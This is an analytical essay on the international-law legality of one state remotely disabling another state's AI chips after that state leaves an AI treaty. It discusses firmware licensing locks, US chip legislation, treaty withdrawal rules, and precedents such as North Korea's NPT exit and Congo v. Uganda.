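# Legality under international law of remotely disabling another state's AI chips

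## How chips can be switched off from abroad, and the case to be judged

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mostly huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference model. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres to train AI models and then run them for users. Engineers have worked out how to fit the chips with locks controlled from another country, and some proposals for an international AI treaty would use such locks to hold states to their commitments. If a state then left the treaty, another government could stop the chips in that state's territory. No international court has ruled on a shutdown like this, so its legality has to be judged under general rules that states developed for other purposes.

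Chips are an attractive place to put a lock because they are scarce and physical. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that data and algorithms, unlike hardware, can be copied and sent around the world by anyone. They report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade, and that a leading developer may use more than 100,000 H100s. Very few companies supply these chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC of Taiwan does the manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands makes key machines for the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a worldwide stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which the research group Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. A government whose chips were disabled would have to get replacements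 from the same few suppliers, some of which might answer to the state that had disabled them. A lock also keeps working after a chip is sold, when export controls no longer have any effect.

### Four ways to stop the computing

The design with the most public detail is offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a manufacturer could add through firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it. A licence here is a small computer file. It names one chip, carries a serial number and states how much work the chip may do. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The chip stores the matching public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. The process then runs as follows:

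1. When the chip starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, it searches its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If everything matches, the chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to an internal meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it computes nothing more.

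Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, a cycle being one tick of the internal clock that paces the chip. The design does not fix a clock speed. Data-centre chips of the H100's generation run at somewhere below 2 gigahertz, so 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion ticks a second, is a fair assumption:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

At 2 gigahertz the same licence would last 5.8 days. "About a week" is therefore right for a chip that runs without a break, but a regulator could set a larger or smaller allowance. Petrie also suggests that chips should ideally store several licences, so that work does not stop while the owner waits for the next one. A chip with one full spare licence could run for almost two weeks after the regulator stopped signing licences.

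Offline licensing matters for the law because the regulator can stop a chip without sending it anything. The chip needs no connection to the regulator. An owner can collect its chips' identification numbers, submit them by email or through a web portal, and carry the signed licences back to machines that have no internet link. To stop the chips, the regulator declines to sign new licences, and each chip halts when its meter reaches zero. This is a licence lapse, in which a chip stops or slows because its time-limited or work-limited licence ran out and nobody renewed it.

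To protect against a stolen key, Petrie proposes that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each licence. The number of signatures required also determines who can cause a shutdown. If nine states hold keys and every licence needs all nine signatures, any one state can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If six signatures are enough, four states must refuse, which makes the shutdown their joint act. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a variant for two blocs that distrust each other. Each bloc supplies its own security processor, and the device locks whenever the two disagree, which would seem to give either bloc a veto over the chip. They also warn that if one bloc alone builds the controlling processor for the other's chips, a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let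 it restrict those chips in ways the other bloc had not expected.

A disabling command is a signal or update that stops a chip that would otherwise keep working. Firmware is again the natural channel. A modern AI chip loads new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it, so the manufacturer can write and sign a version that makes the chip halt. That version must still reach the chip, either over a network connection or through a local operator who installs it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses "kill switch" more broadly, for any means of rapidly shutting down a process that is contributing to harm. Such a switch can sit at many levels, from the hardware to the network, and can cut off one chip or a whole data centre. The paper adds that whoever has technical control of the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. For chips, that party is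 most likely the vendor.

The last method is to cut off a user's access and leave the hardware alone. Many users of AI chips rent time on them from a cloud company instead of owning them, and the company can close their accounts while the machines keep running for other customers. Governments already regulate this kind of access. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires overseas data centres to have an American licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The rule relies on the threat of penalties against companies and does not require a lock inside the chip.

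### What exists and what is only proposed

Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's public slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia was responding to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which summoned the company in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit within US export rules, and Washington had recently agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a switch.

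Even if the denial is true, much of the capability may already be in place. Petrie found from public documents that the H100 appears to have the main security features that offline licensing needs: it checks its firmware for a valid signature, rejects older versions, and has protected memory in which to record this. He estimated that a firmware version of the scheme could be ready within a year, but nobody has decided to write and deploy it. Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards closer monitoring. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The stated aim is to combat smuggling, not to shut anything down.

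The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is also about locating chips rather than disabling them, although its early wording left room for doubt. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification on advanced chips before export. It would also have ordered a study of further mechanisms, including methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy took that phrase to mean slowing the chips down or disabling them with a kill switch, and it is hard to see what else it would cover.

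The House of Representatives rewrote the bill. A committee voted 42 to 0 for the new version on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' tracker page *Chip Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga then proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which drops the study of modified functionality. The amendment requires a mechanism for checking whether exported chips have been diverted. Exporters' options include on-site audits, company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location. Nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

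Under this clause, officials may not read the Act as an instruction to require kill switches. The clause does not stop a manufacturer from building one, and a neighbouring clause preserves whatever enforcement powers the government has under other laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, takes the clause to mean that the Act forbids kill switches, a stronger reading than the wording supports.

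By 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill but had not yet done so. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, had agreed the day before to attach it to the defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. The final text was still to come, so the June wording of the kill-switch clause may yet change. The industry's objection that tracking might not be feasible is also weaker now. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips.

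Locks that serve a treaty have been proposed but not built. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four and firmware-based licensing in three. They left legal and sovereignty questions out of their analysis. One of the four is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They mention mutual kill switches and multilateral licensing as options they did not adopt. Their draft relies mainly on gathering chips into monitored facilities, and it has separate articles on withdrawal and on protective actions against dangerous training.

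### The running example

Suppose a treaty of this kind is in force and uses locks. State A is home to the vendor, the company that designed the chips and signs their firmware. A's regulator holds the licence key. State B joined the treaty, imported chips with locks, and now withdraws. There are 100,000 H100-class chips on B's territory. B's government owns 30,000 of them, and a private company from B owns 40,000. The remaining 30,000 belong to a cloud company that rents them to customers in B and comes from State C, which has no part in the dispute.

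That is about half a per cent of Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for the world's stock. Their rule of thumb is that 10 megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, so the chips draw around 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, which makes the whole fleet worth about $3.1 billion.

State A wants to shut down the chips and has two ways to do it. Its regulator can stop signing licences, and the chips will then stop working one after another as their licences run out, over the following week or so, or later if their owners hold spares. Or A can have the vendor send a disabling command, which takes effect as soon as the chips receive it. In either case, A is the disabling state and B is the withdrawing state.

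The case leaves some facts open because the legal answer can depend on them. B may have complied with the treaty until it left, or it may have been cheating for a year. The chips may be training a model that the treaty bans or running a hospital's records.

### The rules, and the order in which to apply them

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement between states, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention) governs how treaties bind, how they end and how a state may leave one. Custom consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. The Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the consequences of breaking either kind of rule.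 The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of their content as custom.

Under the Articles, a state is responsible for an internationally wrongful act, which is conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations under international law. Conduct includes omissions, so a state can be responsible when its regulator fails to sign a licence, but only if the state had a duty to sign. Neither complying with national law nor breaking it settles whether an act is internationally wrongful. A shutdown that A's own statutes permit, or even require, may still be wrongful towards B. For the same reason, the kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act could affect whether American chips contain a switch, but not whether international law would allow the United States to use it.

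In the example, the first step is to establish who acted, which lawyers call attribution. A's regulator is part of the state, so its refusal to sign is A's refusal. The vendor is a private company, and a state is not ordinarily responsible for what private companies do. That changes if A instructed the vendor to act. Some American proposals would let officials order the use of a kill switch, as Feldgoise and colleagues note.

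Even if the shutdown is A's act, it is unlawful only if it also breaks a rule that binds A. Such rules may include whatever survives of the AI treaty, trade and investment agreements, and the customary rules that protect a state's sovereignty, forbid coercion in matters a state may decide for itself, and prohibit the use of force. If the shutdown breaks none of them, it is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as cutting off aid or expelling diplomats. A would then not need to show that B had cheated or that the chips were dangerous.

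A needs an excuse only if there is a breach. It might argue that B consented to the lock when it joined the treaty. It might call the shutdown a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop or repair a wrong it has committed. It might plead self-defence, or necessity, which covers a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. An authorization from the UN Security Council would be a different kind of justification, since it rests on the UN Charter. Each has its own conditions, and whether most of them are met depends on facts the example leaves open. For instance, A cannot take a countermeasure against a state that has done nothing wrong.

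State B can claim for the loss of its government's 30,000 chips and may also take up the case of its private company. State C may do the same for the cloud company, which may also have rights of its own under a contract or an investment treaty. State A would find it harder to justify disabling the cloud company's 30,000 chips, because an excuse based on B's misconduct works only against B, and State C has committed no wrong that A could cite.

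## What a state still owes after it leaves the treaty

Some of State A's possible excuses depend on State B having done something wrong, but B may have done nothing except leave the AI treaty. A state that leaves in the way the treaty allows breaches no obligation by leaving. If B also met its obligations until it left, it has committed no internationally wrongful act, however alarming its plans are. To rely on these excuses, A would have to show that B breached an obligation before leaving or that its withdrawal was invalid.

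### When a state may leave, and what ends when it does

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent (official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980). If the treaty has no exit clause, a state cannot leave under Article 56 unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

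Article 62 allows a state to leave because circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change radically transforms what they still have to do, and they did not foresee it. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This seems doubtful for a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft restricts chip sales to outsiders and provides for action against dangerous projects in non-member states, so its parties could hardly claim they had not foreseen a rival outside the treaty.

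A state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds, such as changed circumstances, must follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 68. It notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it can carry out its proposal by sending the others a formal instrument. If a party objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them may start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. The state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. On the usual reading, a state that uses the treaty's exit clause follows the steps in that clause instead.

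Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal releases a state from any further duty to perform the treaty, but it does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties had already created by carrying the treaty out. Whether a permission to disable chips is among these depends on how the parties framed it.

The release applies to both states. If the treaty obliged A to keep signing licences for B's chips, that obligation ends on the same day as B's obligation to limit its AI training. The parties can agree otherwise, because Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not "otherwise provide".

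### What the draft treaty asks of a departing state

Article XV of the Scher draft shows how these rules might work for AI. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections. During that time it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves, including by handing over all its "covered chip clusters" to approved control outside its territory or making them permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is any set of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, so B's data centres would count.

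If B obeyed this clause, it would have no working clusters for A to switch off. The dispute could arise only if B defied the clause or the treaty lacked one. A treaty without the clause is a real possibility, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties, and states may refuse to accept them.

B also remains a party throughout the notice period, so all its ordinary duties continue. These are the main ones that it could breach before it left:

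| Article of the draft | Duty while B is a party | How B might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Allow no training run above 10^24 operations; report any above 10^22 in advance and obtain approval | Starting a large run in secret |
| V | Keep covered clusters in declared facilities; update the register at least every 90 days | Moving chips to an undeclared site |
| VII | Accept continuous on-site checks of how the chips are used | Expelling the inspectors |
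| X | Admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | Refusing entry |
| XI | Acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within 5 days | Ignoring the request |
| XV | Help with certification; remove or disable the clusters | Keeping them running |

Article VII of the draft treaty allows, but does not require, the Technical Body to choose "remote deactivation capabilities" as a method. These would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. If the Technical Body had chosen this method, B would probably breach the treaty by removing the mechanism from its chips during the notice period.

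Under Article XV, the remaining parties may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against a former party on credible evidence that it is trying to build or deploy superintelligence. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that states which leave "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". The article itself, however, only sets out what the remaining parties claim they may do to a former party. It does not forbid a former party to own chips or train models, so B would not breach the article by doing either.

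### A clean exit

Suppose that the treaty has no removal clause. B gives full notice, observes every limit for 12 months, and starts a training run above the old threshold on the day after it leaves. The run need not take long. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years, or roughly 730 days, to perform 10^24 operations. B has 100,000 such chips, and if they all worked together as efficiently, the time would be:

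730 days × 16 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.117 days ≈ 2.8 hours

B could therefore pass the threshold on its first day outside the treaty, and A would have no ground for complaint under the treaty. Under Article 13 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act breaches an international obligation only if the state is bound by that obligation when the act occurs. In its commentary, the International Law Commission describes this rule as a guarantee against applying international law retrospectively.

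B would be in breach only if some other obligation applied. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not free a state from duties it has independently of that treaty. Another agreement might impose such a duty, but A would find it hard to establish one under customary law. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with a customary ban on training at that scale. States do have a general customary duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states, but A would need evidence of danger beyond the size of the training run.

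A clause that survives withdrawal would give A a much stronger case, and nuclear suppliers have a model for one. In resolution 1887 (full text in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress*, 2009), the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to export nuclear goods only if the buyer agreed that they could demand the goods back if it ended or left its inspection agreement. The Council also urged them to require that inspections of goods already delivered continue after such an exit. As Ford points out, these passages are not binding. But a chip treaty or supply agreement could make the same terms binding, and B would then commit a new breach if it left the treaty and refused to return the chips or admit inspectors.

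### Breaches that outlast the exit

If B starts the same training run four months into its notice period, it breaches Article IV, because it is still a party and giving notice does not loosen any of its duties. The removal duty is less straightforward. B has the whole 12 months to remove its clusters, so it is not in breach if the chips are still there in month six. If the chips are never removed, B might argue that the duty fell due only when the period ended, and that it was no longer bound by then. A could answer that Article XV requires removal "during" the period, so the breach is complete once the last day has passed, and that B had already broken its separate duty to cooperate if it made no preparations. A better draft would avoid this argument by setting the removal deadline a few months before the exit takes effect.

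B remains responsible for any breach it committed before leaving the treaty. The Commission's commentary relies on the International Court of Justice's 1963 judgment in the *Northern Cameroons* case, which concerned territory that Britain had administered under a UN trusteeship. The Court reasoned that if Britain had violated the trusteeship agreement and caused damage, the end of the trusteeship would not have extinguished a claim for reparation. In resolution 1887, the Security Council likewise affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it committed before withdrawing.

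However, A cannot keep demanding performance. Under the commentary to Article 14, reprinted in Crawford's *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, a breach continues only while the state is bound by the obligation. The 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration is an example. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in a New Zealand harbour, and France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but let both leave early. The three years had ended by the time the tribunal ruled. It found France responsible for the breach but refused to order the agents' return, because France no longer had any obligation to keep them there.

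For chips, this would mean that A could seek reparation for B's failure to remove its clusters, but could not get an order to remove them now just because the treaty once required it. A might seek a similar result through restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. For a secret training run, restitution could include deleting the resulting model, though no tribunal has decided such a claim.

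The same principles apply if B cheated for a year before giving notice and A found out only after B had left. B is still responsible because the breach occurred while B was bound. A would find the breach harder to prove, however, because the treaty no longer requires B to admit inspectors. A also could not use the draft's dispute procedure, which covers only complaints about "another Party". Negotiators could solve both problems by keeping inspections and the dispute procedure available for a fixed period after exit to investigate earlier conduct.

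### An exit that others reject

B may also claim to have left while other states insist that it is still bound. North Korea has been in this position for more than twenty years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. That treaty's exit clause is the model for Article XV. It lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests (quoted in Joyner 2012). The party must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are.

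North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 12 March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 May 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, it claimed "a special status in the Treaty". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* quotes its announcement on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

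It is doubtful that a state can pause its notice in this way. The treaty does not provide for it, and the Vienna Convention, which is too recent to govern the treaty directly, mentions only revocation. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it needed to give a new one. CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal* explains that the notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace, and in 2003 the Council had only one day. But if the January announcement counted as a new notice, this objection applies only until the three months ended on 10 April 2003, more than three years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

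The objection to North Korea's reasons could last longer. In 1993 North Korea cited a routine US-South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, doubted that these had put the country's supreme interests at risk. In 2003 North Korea complained instead that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike, but its one-day exit depended on the 1993 notice, which did not include those reasons.

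The words "if it decides" leave the judgment largely, though probably not entirely, to the departing state. In 2008, in a dispute between Djibouti and France over legal assistance, the International Court of Justice held that a state with similar discretion must exercise it in good faith. An exit for invented reasons might fail that test. Earlier cheating probably would not prevent a state from leaving, however. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot plead changed circumstances if its own breach caused the change, but Article 54 places no such limit on exit clauses. Resolution 1887 also seems to imply that a violator can leave, since it keeps the state responsible for what it did before withdrawing.

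There is no definitive legal opinion on whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. Peace Depot (2024) quotes the UN disarmament office as acknowledging "divergent views" among the parties. It also reports that a table of conference costs still listed North Korea, with a note calling its membership "uncertain". According to Ford, conference organisers kept the country's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied membership and discarding it would have implied a valid exit.

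The Security Council was no clearer in 2009. In the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, one paragraph demands that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests the withdrawal could still be undone, and the next demands that it return to the treaty, which suggests it had already left. The Council's sanctions apply whether or not North Korea has left, since they rest on the UN Charter. South Korea's envoy still called for a "return to the treaty" in April 2026, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. North Korea's envoy replied during that year's review conference that the treaty did not bind his country, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non proliferation treaty* (2026). Finke's statement that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate is therefore too strong.

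If B's exit were disputed like this, whether a training run was lawful would depend on whether the exit was valid. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state that repudiates a treaty without a right to do so commits a material breach. Other parties may then be entitled to suspend the treaty, which could free A from any duty to sign licences. But they would have to give notice and normally wait three months, whereas the chips could run out of licensed work in about a week. If A acted sooner and a tribunal later upheld B's exit, A could not justify any breach of its own obligations as a response to a wrongful act by B.

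### Notice periods, and who decides

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, a third of what Scher and colleagues propose. Finke considers a scenario in which a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them, and reasons that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12. Four months would be fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements.

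This reasoning is hard to apply to a treaty with locks. Finke assumes that members cannot halt each other's AI development by withholding keys, and the recommended treaty has no duty to remove chips before leaving. Where there is such a duty, the notice period must also give inspectors time to find 100,000 chips, move or disable them, and check the result, and four months seems barely enough. If there were no serious rival outside the treaty, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56, it would then be uncertain whether any state could leave, and a state that left anyway would probably start a dispute like North Korea's.

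Finke expressly leaves open how the other members should handle a withdrawal they consider invalid. The Scher draft does not settle this either. It does not require the departing state to identify the extraordinary events it is relying on, and the state's notice goes to the Technical Body, with no copy to the Security Council. The Executive Council can rule on violations, but its initial members are the United States and China, and it needs consensus to act. Article XV does not suspend a Council member's seat during its notice period, so if either country were leaving, it could block a finding against itself until it left.

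## Whether consent to a foreign off switch can be taken back

State A could also argue that State B consented to the lock when it joined the AI treaty. Consent does not require B to have broken any obligation, so it could cover a lawful withdrawal. The difficulty is that B consented as a party, and A wants to rely on that consent after B has left the treaty and told A not to interfere with the chips.

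### What counts as consent

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act by one state does not wrong another state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A would have to prove that the consent was valid and that the act stayed within its limits.

Consent is valid only if someone with authority gives it freely and the state actually expresses it. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. A could not rely on B's consent to a switch that the vendor had hidden. But refusing to sell B any chips without locks probably would not count as coercion. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties procured by the threat or use of force, and the states that negotiated it condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration instead of adding it to the article.

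Conduct can express consent. In 1910 the Indian nationalist Vinayak Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. An arbitral tribunal held that the recapture had not violated France's sovereignty, a result the Commission explains as implicit consent. A might argue that B consented in the same way by importing chips that it knew had locks. This argument seems weak, because the purchase shows that B knew the chips could be stopped, but not that B agreed to let A stop them if B left a treaty.

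Consent excuses only acts within its limits. In the Commission's example, a state that lets another state's commercial aircraft cross its airspace has not consented to flights carrying troops. Similarly, if B agreed that its licences could lapse when four of nine key-holding states refused to sign, it did not agree to let A send a disabling command alone. If the treaty allows deactivation when inspectors cannot verify compliance, as one option in the draft by Scher and colleagues does, B could argue that once it has lawfully left the treaty, there is no compliance left to verify.

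B's consent also works only against B. It would give A no excuse towards State C, whose cloud company owns 30,000 of the chips.

### Does the permission end with the treaty?

The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. B's permission is a term of the AI treaty and has no other source.
2. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, B's exit ends the duty to perform the treaty and preserves only what the parties had already created by carrying it out.
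3. A permission that A has not yet used creates nothing of this kind. It allows A to act if some future event occurs.
4. A needs consent that is in force when the shutdown happens. B could waive its claim afterwards, but it has no reason to.
5. A therefore has no consent to rely on once B has left.

A could argue that the permission survives:

1. The parties carried out the treaty when A's vendor delivered locked chips to B. A allowed the sale because of the lock, so the permission belongs to a legal situation that already existed when B left.
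2. The lock was meant to restrain a state that left. A permission that expired on departure would fail when A needed it.
3. A state can bind itself for the future. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that entering into such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty.
4. The permission therefore lasts as long as the chips do.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether delivering the chips turned a permission for the future into an established right. B's position seems stronger. Delivery completed the sale, but A's power to stop the chips still depended on later events. The argument from purpose is also weaker than it looks, because a lock also restrains a member that cheats and still works during the notice period. A's case would be much stronger if the treaty named withdrawal as a reason for a shutdown. Scher and colleagues suggest a licensing system of this kind,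 in which the other parties could "stop approving their licenses and incapacitate their chips" if a country withdrew.

### Congo v. Uganda

The leading case on taking back consent concerns Ugandan troops, whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo let operate against rebels in its eastern border region in the late 1990s. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol agreeing that their armies would cooperate on border security. On 28 July President Kabila announced the end of "the presence of all foreign military forces", although he named only Rwanda's troops. At a summit on 7 and 8 August the Congo accused Uganda of invading. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found the July statement ambiguous but held that the Congo had withdrawn any consent by 8 August at the latest (*Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005*).

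In paragraph 47 of *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the ICJ reasoned that the consent was older than the protocol and "could thus be withdrawn at any time". It required no notice period or special form of words. If B's permission rests on a minister's letter or years of toleration, B can therefore end it with a clear protest.

The judgment gives less guidance on consent given in a treaty. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, infer that a state must follow the treaty's rules to withdraw formal consent. That is a fair reading, since the Court relied on the fact that the protocol was not the source of the consent. They also write that the Court rejected the idea that a state can withdraw consent to intervention at will. This goes too far, because the Court allowed the Congo to do almost exactly that.

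In July 1999 the Congo, Uganda and other states signed the Lusaka ceasefire agreement, which set out how foreign forces would leave. Uganda argued in the same case that the agreement gave its troops permission to stay in the meantime. The Court disagreed, because the agreement only set out how to manage the withdrawal. *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* concluded that the Congo had consented on the terms of that agreement and later ones. An AI treaty that only described how the locks would operate after a party left could produce the same disagreement, so negotiators would do better to state that the departing party consents.

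The Congo's consent covered only certain places and objectives, even while it lasted. Likewise, A's permission to stop a dangerous training run would not extend to a hospital's records.

### Arrangements that outlast a change of mind

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, shows that states can agree to terms that still bind them after they withdraw. Under its sunset clause, quoted by DLA Piper (2024), investments that exist when a state's withdrawal takes effect stay protected for another 20 years. Britain's withdrawal took effect on 27 April 2025, so the clause binds it until 2045. Italy left in 2016 but still faces many claims under the clause, according to Linklaters' *UK to exit the Energy Charter Treaty*.

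States have tried to limit the clause by acting together, an option that a state departing alone does not have. Kehl and Wuschka, in *The Energy Charter Treaty at a Tipping Point*, consider both terminating the treaty and departing from it through an agreement among several states. In a related step, the European Union and its members agreed that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply to disputes within the EU and never did, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU notifies exit from Energy Charter Treaty*. The EU approved that agreement in *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

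A chip treaty could copy this structure and cover every locked chip in B on the day B leaves. The two cases are only partly similar, because B would have to tolerate another government's power to stop machines in its territory, while a state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty has to go on treating investors in its territory properly. A tribunal would probably want clearer wording before finding that B had accepted this.

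Nuclear inspection agreements can end when a state leaves a treaty or continue afterward. The standard agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty, so a valid exit also ends the inspections. The agency also has older agreements that cover particular reactors or supplies of fuel, notably in India, Israel and Pakistan. Since the 1970s, its policy has been to tie the length of such agreements to the use of the items they cover. A chip treaty should likewise tie the permission to the chip and its working life, so that it does not depend on B's membership.

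Inspectors need the host state to let them in. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of December 2002, even though they still had a legal right to be there. Its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had not yet taken effect on any reading. A chip lock works without B's cooperation. A could probably use it even without the right to do so, so the terms of the consent may be B's only protection.

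The Guantánamo Bay lease is the best-known example of a permission that a state cannot end alone. Cuba leased the land to the United States in 1903, and a 1934 treaty continues the lease until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has rejected the lease as coerced since soon after the 1959 revolution and refuses the annual rent of about $4,000, but the United States has stayed. No international court has ruled on the dispute, so the lease is better evidence of what states have agreed to and enforced than of what a court would uphold. The United States also occupies the land it claims a right to use, whereas B would possess the chips and could try to remove the locks.

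### Advance consent to force

States have also given other states standing permission to intervene. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey each had a right to "take action" if the island's new constitutional order was broken and they could not agree on a joint response. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. Cyprus disputes that "action" ever included force. The treaty also limited any action to the sole aim of restoring the 1960 order, and five decades of military presence and a divided island are very hard to reconcile with that aim. A treaty that let A disable chips to restore compliance would have a similar limit. It might allow A to suspend licences until inspectors returned, but not to ruin the chips.

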